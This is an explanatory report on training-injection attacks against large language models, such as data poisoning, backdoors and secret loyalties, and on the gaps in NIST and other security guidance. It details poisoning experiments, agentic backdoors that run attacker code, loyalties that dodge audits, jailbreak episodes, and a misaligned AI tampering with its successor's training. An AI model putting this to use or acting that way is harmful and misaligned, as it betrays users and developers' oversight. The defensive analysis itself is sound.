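# Defending large language models against training injection: existing security frameworks and their gaps

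## What is a training injection attack, and where can it enter?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word fragment. Its behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written by developers. Training on very large amounts of text adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the predictions are good. Further training on smaller sets of examples and rewards shapes how the model answers questions, writes code or declines requests. A training injection attack is any deliberate, unauthorized change to what the model learns, made through its data, code, reward signals, starting weights or training run.

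A training injection attack is hard to detect once the model has been trained. Tampering with ordinary software changes its code, and security tools can flag the change. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue in *AI Integrity* that poisoned training data may leave no such obvious trace, because the attacker's change becomes part of the model's learned behaviour. Developers therefore have to do much of the defensive work while they are still making the model.

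### Poisoning, backdoors and prompt injection

"Training injection" is not a settled term. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, does not list it in the glossary of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Its general term is "poisoning", which means interfering with a model during training. NIST divides this into data poisoning, where the attacker controls part of the training data, and model poisoning, where the attacker controls the model's parameters or alters the training process.

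Other writers categorize these attacks differently. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers use "poisoning" inconsistently. Some use it only for attacks in which the attacker supplies bad data and the victim trains on it. Others also include attacks in which the attacker trains a compromised model and gives it to the victim. An employee who edits the reward function in the developer's own training run fits neither description well. People also use the word too broadly. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) notes that they apply it to the documents a model looks up while answering, its stored memories and the descriptions of its tools. Changing those does not alter the model's weights, so it is not training injection.

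Training injection can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when it receives a particular input, called the trigger. In an example from Anthropic, a poisoned model leaks sensitive data whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase.

Despite its similar name, prompt injection acts on a model that has already been trained. The attacker puts instructions in text that the model reads while working, such as an email it has to summarize. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes prompt injection as adding instructions δ to a query x while the parameters θ stay the same, and data poisoning as adding training examples that shift the parameters by Δθ = θ′ − θ_clean. A prompt injection affects the sessions that take in the planted text, while changed weights reach everyone who uses the model.

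Training injection can be hard to distinguish from manipulation of the web pages a system reads when it answers a query. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that coordinated groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state, falsely, that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary can draw on web pages at query time, so the episode does not show that anyone had altered a model's training.

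### How developers make a language model

In *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) document the whole pipeline for an open model with 16 billion parameters. They also released six checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) covering every major stage of training.

Developers first collect data by scraping the web themselves or taking datasets that others have assembled. The Instella team drew its web text from a published Nvidia dataset and added collections of mathematics, code and science. Developers then filter out duplicates, private information and low-quality or suspicious text. Some of the selection is now automatic. For the last phase of fine-tuning, the Instella team used one model to diagnose the errors of the model in training and a larger one to turn the diagnoses into search queries. Most of the 512,000 examples came from those searches.

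Pre-training is the longest stage of training. Instella-MoE, for example, trained on 7.1 trillion tokens (word fragments) of general text, then on about 100 billion tokens weighted towards science and reasoning, and then went through two rounds that taught it to handle longer documents.

Post-training uses far less data than pretraining and has a more direct effect on how the model treats its users. Instella-MoE's post-training began with supervised fine-tuning on about 2.9 million example conversations. The team then used 150,000 pairs of answers, one better and one worse, to teach the model which kind to prefer. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempted about 29,800 prompts and received a reward when its answer met the stated constraints. Each stage started from the previous stage's checkpoint. At release, a developer publishes the final weights or serves them over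 the internet, together with the supporting files the model needs to run.

Liu and colleagues trained this model "from scratch" but still relied on outside sources at almost every step. The datasets came largely from other organizations, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and the answer pairs from two of Alibaba's Qwen models.

### Eight entry points

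The numbered list gives the places where an attacker can intervene, with the stage in brackets.

1. Public web data (collection). An outsider can reach it, since anyone can publish a page that a developer later scrapes. Some datasets consist of web addresses and not of text, and NIST notes that an attacker may be able to buy domains on such a list and replace their content. What the outsider lacks is control. The planted text may not survive filtering or reach a training run at all, and Banerjee and Aarne call the method "spray and pray".

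2. Purchased or labelled data (collection, mostly for post-training). Data vendors, hired labellers and the publishers of open datasets can reach it. Other outsiders need a way into one of those organizations or into the developer. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, an analysis by Microsoft's security researchers, name poisoned datasets among the routes by which an attacker can hijack a coding agent and get malicious code to run.

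3. Synthetic data (collection). Here another model writes the training examples. Whoever controls that model has direct access, and an outsider has indirect access by poisoning what the model itself learned from. The indirect route is weak by default. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) reports that ordinary poisoning mostly fades on the way into synthetic data, because few ordinary queries come near the poisoned topic or the trigger. The same work also presents an attack designed to raise the spread, so the fading is no safeguard against someone who plans for it.

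4. User feedback (post-training). Any user can reach it if the developer trains on ratings of the model's answers. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, showed that one user with only prompts and up or down votes could plant invented facts, false financial news and insecure coding habits. They simulated the feedback and trained small open models on it, so how well a large commercial service would resist remains unmeasured.

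5. Reward signals (post-training). In reinforcement learning a program or a second model scores each attempt, and the model learns whatever earns a high score. Altering the scorer directly takes inside access. An outsider can still bend it indirectly where the scoring model has itself learned from user votes or bought-in comparisons. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, guidance from a non-profit for software security, counts reward functions among the assets that need restricted access.

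6. Training code and packages (every stage). Changing the developer's own code takes inside access, but the packages it relies on come from outside. OWASP warns that such components run in the same environment as the training data and the model's parameters, and may be able to alter both. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) takes a package compromise modelled on a documented attack on PyTorch, a widely used training library, as one of its test cases. The filtering code belongs here too. A changed filter can admit poisoned text or quietly discard good text, and Fendley and colleagues describe poisoning by deletion as an understudied area.

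7. A borrowed base model (the start of post-training). Many developers skip pre-training and build on a model that someone else has published. An outsider can exploit this by publishing a compromised one. NIST cites research in which backdoors survived both later fine-tuning and additional safety training. A borrowed tokenizer carries a similar risk.

8. A swapped checkpoint (between stages, or before release). The attacker trains a poisoned copy elsewhere and puts it in place of the real weights, and the next stage builds on it. This takes inside access to the developer's storage, whether through an employee or a break-in. Cruder edits worry Banerjee and Aarne less: zeroed weights are visible, and random noise shows up as a sudden drop in quality against the logged results of earlier checkpoints.

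Whether an attacker needs inside access is better judged by who produces a training input and who can write to it before training begins than by the stage of training. Banerjee and Aarne summarize access by stage, saying that attacks on post-training data need inside access and attacks on pre-training data do not. That is roughly right for a closed company that keeps its fine-tuning data private, though they concede exceptions in a footnote, including user ratings. It fits open development badly. The Instella team's fine-tuning and preference data came mainly from published datasets, so an outsider with access to those sources could have reached the late stages of training as easily as the early ones.

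An attacker can also combine several entry points. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines attacks that poison both the fine-tuning examples and the preference data, and concludes that the usual practice of checking each stage separately gives a misleading picture of the risk.

### Attackers and their aims

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers. States have money, knowledge of unpublished software flaws and the means to recruit employees, and are restrained mainly by the diplomatic damage that exposure would cause. Insiders come next. An engineer who works on training data every day knows where the monitoring is weak, though the threat of prosecution deters some insiders.

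Executives are a special case among insiders because they can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review that might catch them. A chief executive may even be the person who grants authorization, so "unauthorized" has a clear meaning only if the company has decided in advance who may change a training run and whose approval they need. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* also singles out state actors, and expects several to have covert access inside the leading companies by the time AI research is automated.

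Activists work from the outside, mostly through public web data. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a campaign to make chatbots useless. AdNews reported that a Reddit group on data poisoning, started in January, had 46,000 followers in August 2026, but this shows only interest and is not evidence that any model learned something false. Banerjee and Aarne expect similarly crude methods from terrorist groups, and leave financially motivated criminals off their main list because the attacks take a lot of effort for a low return. Hillel and colleagues planted false financial news with only a user's ordinary access, which somewhat weakens that argument.

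The attacker may also be an AI system. A misaligned agent, one whose goals differ from those its developer intended, could tamper with its successor's training to pass on its own goals. Developers already use models to write code and intend to automate AI research with them, and Banerjee and Aarne expect such an agent to have ample opportunity unless safeguards prevent it.

These attackers have different aims. The simplest is to make the model perform worse, which ordinary benchmarks tend to reveal. A political slant is harder to measure, but it appears consistently, so repeated questions on sensitive topics reveal it. A backdoor can go undetected in all of these tests because it changes the model's behavior only when its trigger is present.

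Banerjee and Aarne rate secret loyalty as the most severe threat in the long term. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines it as a deliberately instilled, undisclosed orientation towards advancing the interests of a particular actor, called the principal. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* names hostile states and AI company executives as possible principals, and distinguishes secret loyalties from those a developer documents openly, which public scrutiny and market pressure can address. A narrow loyalty needs a specific cue and leads to a fixed action, much like a backdoor, while a broad one would have the model look for opportunities in every conversation and choose its own means.

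Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built the first experimental examples near the narrow end. Their models encouraged extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already showed matching extreme views. Otherwise, they behaved as normal assistants. Models learned a fixed-trigger backdoor much faster under the same training conditions, which suggests that loyalties are harder to instil.

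A training injection attack is intentional by definition, and a model's behaviour alone does not establish intent. In July 2025, users found that xAI's model Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended. If that is correct, the behaviour was not a secret loyalty, but users would have seen the same answers if someone had trained it in deliberately.

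### Integrity, digests, signatures, attestations and provenance

Integrity means that nobody has changed the data, code or weights without authorization. Suppose a labelling firm delivers a file of answer pairs, and an intruder reverses the preferred answer in 200 of them before training. The file still loads and looks normal, but it has lost its integrity. Stealing the file would instead breach confidentiality, which has separate defences.

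A digest is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing even one comma in the file produces a different digest. If the developer recorded the digest on delivery and computes it again before training, the 200 reversed pairs will show up as a mismatch. NIST recommends the same check for web datasets, where the provider publishes the digests and whoever downloads the data compares them with the digests of the downloaded files.

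An intruder who can replace a file may also be able to replace the digest stored beside it. A digital signature makes the swap detectable. The labelling firm signs the digest with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the firm signed exactly that file. The signature shows who vouched for the contents, but not that they are harmless. If a labeller had reversed the pairs before the firm signed, every check would still pass.

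An attestation is a signed, machine-readable statement of how a file was produced, and it identifies the file by its digest. For example, a filtering server might attest that it ran version 14 of the filter on the file with digest A and produced the file with digest B.

Provenance is the record of where data or a model came from and what people did to it. For example, Instella-MoE's preference-tuned checkpoint came from a fine-tuned checkpoint and a published set of answer pairs written by two Qwen models. Liu and colleagues give this history in a written report. Turning it into an attestation would require adding the digest of each file and signing the result.

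## How much does an attacker need to inject, and has it happened?

For several years, researchers measured data poisoning as a percentage of the training data. This implied that attacking a larger model takes more poisoned text, because larger models train on more data. But in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of every size they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Other researchers have since planted more harmful backdoors in small models, but there is little public evidence that anyone has done this to a commercial model.

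### The 250-document experiment

The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The largest model was thus trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They randomly scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

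The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it straight after pre-training. They used perplexity, a score of how unpredictable a text is, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

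They then tested whether the result held for other behaviours and stages of training. In one experiment, they resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The poisoned share of the data ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but models that had seen the same number of poisoned samples switched language about equally often. In another, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. They saw the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

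The table compares the two ways of measuring the attack. The 0.1% column shows how many documents an attacker would need if the attack required poisoning 0.1% of the training text, the share used in earlier work. The calculation uses the experiment's average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document.

| Model size | Training text (tokens) | Documents needed at a fixed 0.1% share | Share of the text that 250 documents make up |
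|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 24,000 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |

If a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough, adding clean text does not weaken the attack. A larger scrape of the web helps the attacker, since it takes in more pages that an outsider can write to. A filter that removes most of the poisoned documents may still leave enough for the attack to work.

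Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. They also leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model tested was much smaller than frontier models, and that producing gibberish is very different from following a hidden policy of leaking data. The 250-document figure therefore applies to one simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and it should not be used as a general estimate for backdoors.

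### Model size and the type of behaviour

Larger models appear to learn more from each poisoned example. Bowen and colleagues (2024) compared 24 models and, as Banerjee and Aarne summarize the result, the larger ones picked up malicious behaviour more quickly from small amounts of poisoned data. This may help to explain why the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs is nearly constant across model sizes. A larger model usually trains on more clean text, which could weaken the poison a little, but it also needs fewer examples to learn a pattern. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a similar pattern for adapters, small add-on files that adjust an existing model. A reliable backdoor took at least 23 poisoned examples in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 15 or fewer in one with 7 billion.

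Other fine-tuning experiments support the idea that an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned examples, but the number differs widely between them. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) found a threshold of about 50 examples for a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, across models from 1 to 8 billion parameters and datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. *SilentCall* (2026) tested a more complex backdoor that makes an agent secretly call an outside tool. Across 161 training runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, and success became common only from about 1,000. The experiments used different models and definitions of success, so the gap between 50 and 1,000 is only a rough sign that complex behaviour takes more poisoned examples.

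*SilentCall* also reports a limit on the share of poisoned examples an attacker can use. The benign examples teach the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent. If the poisoned examples outnumber them, the model misbehaves even without the trigger, so a tester can catch it without knowing the trigger.

Some attacks do not fit the fixed-count rule. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack that can make a model speak more warmly of Catholicism when a prompt mentions Ronald Reagan. The share of poison mattered in this attack, as 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 with 6,000. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), clean data strengthened an attack that trained a model to answer Michael in German. Training Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on 100,000 poisoned examples alone produced this behaviour at most 4% of the time, but 500 poisoned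 examples mixed with 100,000 clean ones were enough to plant it. With 400, the behaviour disappeared. A suspicious dataset that shows no effect when tested by itself may therefore still be unsafe to mix with others.

### Backdoors in agents that run commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied the two questions that Souly and colleagues had left open, which were whether a backdoor survives post-training and whether it can produce more complex behaviour. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that works through a computer's command line, using only clean data for fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The backdoor makes the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice.

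The backdoor survived all three stages of post-training. In one version, the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, which a user's own request might contain. The largest model issued the malicious command for 92.7% of the test prompts with such a path, the middle one for 51.9% and the smallest for 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string of characters inserted into an unrelated task, the figures were 10.5%, 4.0% and 2.1%. The agent attempted each prompt 32 times, and a single malicious command counted as a successful attack, so the rate per attempt is lower.

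At a share of 0.1%, this attack used about 500,000 documents, far more than the one by Souly and colleagues. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the largest model issued the command for 1.4% of prompts with the rare string and for none without it. They ran that test on only one trained model. All three model sizes were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment shows that larger models were more vulnerable to the same dose, but not how many documents an attacker would need for a frontier model trained on far more data.

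Minnich and colleagues warned in November 2026 that poisoned checkpoints, like poisoned datasets, can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code.

An attacker who can edit the weights may not need poisoned examples. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that changing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside a model, could turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent. Frontier AI agents were able to spot the abnormal edits. Comparing digests would also expose the edit, unless the attacker was the one who published the edited model.

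For agents, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to monitor the model's actions than to guarantee clean data. Whatever the trigger, the agent eventually has to run a command. A company can confine the agent to an isolated environment, limit its permissions and require a person to approve risky commands. Hu and colleagues also suggest favouring trusted sources and screening the pre-training text, but expect screening to miss poison that reads like ordinary technical writing.

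### The DeepSeek R1 claim

The researchers ran all of these experiments on models they had trained or altered themselves. The best-known claim about a model in public use concerns R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. In the post *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) say that R1 had learned from a public GitHub repository where Pliny, a pseudonymous jailbreaker, had published jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. When a user mentioned Pliny and asked R1 to "liberate" itself, the model dropped its restrictions, reportedly without searching the internet. Banerjee and Aarne state as fact that Pliny "successfully backdoored" the model, citing only that post.

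The evidence is weak. Figueroa and Pliny inferred what was in the training data from the model's answers, without access to the data. They give no success rate, and they did not run the same request without Pliny's name or on a model that had never seen the repository. The request was an attempted jailbreak, so it might have worked on R1 even if the repository was not in its training data. R1 could also have picked up Pliny's reputation from news articles and social media posts and complied for that reason.

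Even if the repository was in the training data, that would not prove a training injection attack, which has to be deliberate. Pliny had published jailbreaks for more than 25 models, and developers routinely scrape GitHub, so R1 could have learned from them without anyone planning it. Figueroa and Pliny point to a July 2024 discussion in which a participant predicted that planted text would take about six months to show up in new models. The timing fits the prediction, but that does not show what DeepSeek trained on.

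A similar episode shows how easily people confuse poisoning with prompt injection. Pliny got Alibaba's Qwen chatbot to recite obscene song lyrics, and some observers blamed poisoned training data. In The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks gives a simpler explanation, indirect prompt injection. He says the chatbot had a search tool, and a key phrase led it to Pliny's GitHub page, where it found the lyrics. That would not explain R1's behavior if the model really was offline, but Figueroa and Pliny's post is the only evidence that it was.

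R1 has also shown behaviour that looks more like a backdoor. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* describes a coding task for which R1 wrote secure code. When the researchers added that the customer was a financial institution based in Tibet, the code contained severe security flaws. As with Grok 4, we cannot tell from the answers alone whether someone trained this in deliberately or whether it is a side effect of training the model to treat Tibet as a forbidden subject.

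### Compromised packages, model hubs and web archives

Attacks on the software around AI models are much better documented. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two malicious versions of a Microsoft package for building AI agents appeared on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. The malicious versions stole credentials for Microsoft's Azure cloud and for systems that build and publish software. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* covers the Miasma worm, which spread through software packages in June 2026 and then attacked Microsoft's repositories on GitHub. Its first wave poisoned 32 packages published under a Red Hat name. The attackers had hijacked the publishing credentials, so the malicious packages carried genuine signatures under SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a standard for showing how software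 was built.

Kovacs describes stolen credentials and NSFOCUS describes compromised code, but neither case is evidence that a model's behaviour changed. Such attacks still matter for training because someone with a developer's cloud credentials may be able to reach its datasets and checkpoints.

Attackers have also uploaded malicious files to model hubs, the websites where developers share weights. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) cites files, documented in 2024, that ran code as soon as a user loaded the model. Hubs responded with scanners and a safer file format. These address code that runs at loading but do not examine what the model has learned, so a hub can pass a file as clean even if the model has a backdoor.

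An attacker can get text into a web archive without breaking in. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), examined Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies text for many language models. By November 2025 the archive held about 40,000 English-language pages from Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites, up from 37 articles a year earlier. DFRLab thinks the network is almost certainly intended to influence language models.

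However, pages in an archive may never reach a model. DFRLab tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B by giving it the opening of a known article and checking whether it could reproduce the rest. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before most of the Pravda pages existed, so the test could not show whether models have learned from them. The model did reproduce most of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed biological laboratories in Ukraine. DFRLab found no trace of material from another Russian campaign, Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites.

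DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised". A large model recited the RT article when given its opening sentence, which is good evidence that state propaganda reached the model's weights. But RT wrote the article for human readers, and the test did not measure whether the model repeats the article's claims to users who ask about Ukraine.

### Filtering, later training and undetected attacks

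None of these cases confirms that an outsider deliberately changed how a commercial model behaves. One possible reason is that most planted text never reaches a model. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used simulated posts to estimate how much text planted in website comment sections is lost before training. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl had comments. Of the simulated comments on those pages, 71.9% survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the remainder passed the filters of an open training dataset. Multiplying these three rates gives a chance of about 0.13% that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data.

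At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Graf and colleagues think that automated commenting could manage this, so the filters make the attack harder but don't rule it out. The estimate is for one set of filters, and a commercial developer's may be stricter. Some routes fail altogether, such as automated web advertisements, whose text does not appear in the version of the page that Common Crawl saves.

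Later training can weaken the poison's effect further. Graf and colleagues trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. After pre-training on data containing 0.1% poison, the largest model preferred the favoured company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After ordinary fine-tuning, the gap shrank to less than three percentage points. Larger models kept less of the bias than smaller ones, whereas Hu and colleagues found the opposite for their backdoor.

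The type of behaviour may explain the difference. A general preference affects many answers, so fine-tuning on ordinary conversations has many chances to correct it. Clean fine-tuning data will rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, so there is little chance of correcting the backdoor. If this is right, post-training offers some protection against propaganda and much less against backdoors. Neither team tested this explanation directly, and both worked with models far smaller than commercial ones.

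Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also notes that a successful backdoor is inherently hard to detect, so the lack of confirmed incidents is only limited evidence that none have occurred. The poisoned models that Hu and colleagues built scored about the same as clean ones on standard tests and never issued the malicious command on a separate set of ordinary command-line tasks. Few people outside a company have a reason to look for a backdoor in its models.

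This argument applies to some attacks more than others. A successful propaganda campaign would change what a chatbot tells many users, which researchers could measure, but a backdoor built for a single target might never be discovered. The difficulty of detecting such backdoors does not show that they exist. To settle a case like DeepSeek R1, investigators would need the developer's records of what went into training, including where each file came from and who could change it.

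## Which guidance covers training today, and is any of it common?

Several organizations have published guidance on protecting AI training, but leading developers have not agreed on any of it as shared rules. The most thorough document comes from NIST, which lets each developer choose which parts apply. Large AI companies have sought certification under an international standard, but that standard contains very little about training.

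### Four tests for a common framework

A common framework against training injection would have to pass four tests.

1. Training: it addresses how developers make a model, including the data, code, rewards and weights, and not only how people use the finished product.
2. Checking: an assessor with access to the developer's records could decide whether the developer had met each requirement.
3. Coverage: it deals with all eight entry points, from public web data to a swapped checkpoint.
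4. Adoption: several leading developers have publicly committed to it.

Wide adoption matters because a company that fine-tunes another developer's model inherits any tampering from the original training run, and its own precautions cannot undo it. Adoption also needs to be checked, since the attacker may be an insider. A company's assurance that nobody tampered with its model is worth little if it comes from someone who could have done the tampering.

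### NIST's practices for AI development

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) extends NIST's general framework for secure software to AI models. NIST published it in July 2024 as SP 800-218A and calls it a "profile", meaning a version of a framework adapted to one use. A 2023 executive order had required the profile. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but NIST still plans to draw on the profile in its newer AI guidance.

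The profile covers collecting data, designing, training, fine-tuning and evaluating models, and building them into other software, but not running finished systems. Each task has a high, medium or low priority. The advice under a task consists of recommendations, which developers should follow; considerations, which they should think about following; and explanatory notes.

Practice PW.3 deals most directly with data poisoning. The general software framework has no equivalent. Under PW.3, developers confirm the integrity of their data before using it to train, test, fine-tune or align a model. It has three tasks:

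- PW.3.1 (high priority): Analyse the data for signs of poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering, and reduce the risks as necessary. Developers should verify the data's integrity and, where they know it, its provenance. They should also choose suitable methods for examining and cleaning the data, such as anomaly detection and filtering.
- PW.3.2 (medium priority): Track the provenance of all this data when known, and document which data have no known provenance.
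- PW.3.3 (medium priority): Include adversarial samples, which are examples built to attack or mislead a model, in the training and testing data so that the model resists attacks better.

PW.3.1 combines integrity checks, which catch changes made after a supplier delivers the data, with examination of the contents, which may catch poisoning that happened before delivery. Booth and colleagues list methods for that examination but do not specify how well any of them must work.

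A developer can comply with PW.3.2 just by recording that it does not know where most of its web text came from. That record is still useful after an incident, because investigators would know which data to examine first.

As a side effect, PW.3.3 gives employees a legitimate reason to put hostile examples into training data, which an insider could use as cover. Booth and colleagues recommend a process for testing the samples and "appropriate guardrails" on their use, but do not specify who should approve them.

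#### Weights, reward models and pipelines

Software security has traditionally focused on source code. Booth and colleagues say that model weights, training pipelines and reward models (the scoring models used in reinforcement learning) also need protection. They recommend storing reward models separately from the models and data, so that an intruder who reaches one store does not automatically reach the others. They also recommend that developers give people and programs only the access they need, allow only indirect access to the weights, and consider preventing all human access to them.

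Two further high-priority tasks require developers to protect training data and weights from unauthorized modification and to monitor their integrity continuously. For weights, Booth and colleagues suggest additional measures in proportion to the risk, such as encryption, digests, digital signatures and multi-party authorization, which requires two or more people to approve a sensitive change. They do not suggest multi-party authorization for changes to training data, although an employee who can edit preference data without a second person's approval can indirectly change the weights through the next training run.

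The profile also covers the training environment. It recommends that developers monitor activity in the training pipeline and changes to the model registry, which stores successive versions of a model. This monitoring could reveal a swapped checkpoint. Developers should also verify the integrity, provenance and security of anything from outside before using it, including base models, datasets, reward models and adapters.

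Together these practices cover most of the eight entry points. The profile does not mention synthetic data or user feedback, although PW.3 applies to both once a developer trains on them. PW.3 offers little practical help with feedback, because a file of malicious votes from real users can match its digest and have a fully documented origin.

#### What an assessor could check

Compliance with the profile is harder to check. Booth and colleagues describe it as a starting point for planning, "not a checklist to follow". They expect organizations to adapt the tasks, leave some out, and weigh risk, cost and feasibility when deciding how much effort to put into each one.

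This flexibility makes sense for a document addressed to everyone from frontier developers to companies buying a chatbot, but two developers can follow the profile and have very different defences. One might sign every checkpoint and require two approvals to replace it, while the other might decide that encryption and a short list of authorized staff are proportionate to the risk. The profile has no pass mark or graded levels that a customer could use to judge which developer had done enough.

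A developer can also keep most of the evidence to itself. Booth and colleagues mention attestations of the integrity and provenance of training datasets as an example of evidence that development tools could produce, but only in a note on a medium-priority task. They list disclosing the provenance of training data only as something to consider. A customer can negotiate a contract that sets out how each company will attest to its part of the work, but the companies decide what goes in it.

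Another limitation is that training is hard to track. Developers can track the source code that defines a model with the usual tools for versioning and reproducible builds, but the final weights exist only after training and fine-tuning. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that "limitations in tracking all aspects of collection, processing, and training arise" at that point. They advise developers to introduce secure practices as far as possible and to document what those practices do not cover. A developer could therefore follow the advice and still be unable to show that the declared data and code produced the final weights.

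The profile also gives high priority to scanning every model for backdoors, but current methods cannot reliably find a backdoor when the tester does not know its trigger.

Adopting the profile involves no certificate or public declaration, so outsiders would have no easy way of knowing whether leading developers use it internally.

### NIST's unfinished control overlays

NIST is working on guidance that could make these practices easier to check. Its SP 800-53 catalogue lists security controls for information systems, and many organizations already have staff and procedures for applying and assessing them. An overlay adapts these controls to a particular technology. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* proposes an overlay for AI developers that would map the controls to the practices in SP 800-218A, so an assessor could test familiar controls instead of interpreting broad recommendations.

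As of early December 2026, NIST had not published any of the overlays, even as a draft for public comment. The project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026. The project's name included "Securing AI Systems" until October 20, 2026, when NIST changed it after an executive order required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The project still covers the same kind of system, and the older documents keep their titles.

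The drafts are well behind schedule. At the time of the concept paper, NIST hoped to issue the first draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In the outline, NIST (2026) moved the target to the third quarter of that fiscal year, April to June. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reported in May that Victoria Pillitteri, who manages the NIST group doing the work, expected a draft on predictive AI that summer and one on AI agents by early autumn.

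NIST plans a general volume, NISTIR 8605, and four overlays:

- 8605A: using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- 8605B: adapting and using generative AI
- 8605C: security controls for AI developers
- 8605D: using AI agents

The developer volume matters most for training injection, but NIST plans to release it fourth, after the general volume and the overlays on predictive and generative AI. NIST intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

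Based on the outline, each entry in the developer volume might name a control, specify whether it applies during training, deployment or maintenance, explain how to adapt it to AI, and link it to an attack in NIST's taxonomy. That structure would suit an assessor well. The candidates include controls on provenance, the authenticity of components, the integrity of software and information, and who may make changes.

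The outline, however, is for predictive AI. Its two examples are a system that forecasts when machinery will need repair and one that screens job applicants. NIST also assumes that the organization already has the controls for a system of "moderate" impact. In NIST's general scheme, the level above moderate is for systems whose compromise could have severe or catastrophic effects, and a widely used model with a secret loyalty would probably belong there. NIST says it will revisit the assumption in light of comments, so the developer volume could start from a stricter baseline.

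NIST is also revising the taxonomy behind the overlays. On November 9, 2026, it released a draft of a new edition that focuses on attacks on AI agents, with comments open until December 18 (NIST, 2026). The January outline refers to the 2025 edition. NIST says that even the finished overlays will be voluntary, so publication alone would not satisfy the adoption test.

### OWASP's lists and MITRE's catalogue of attacks

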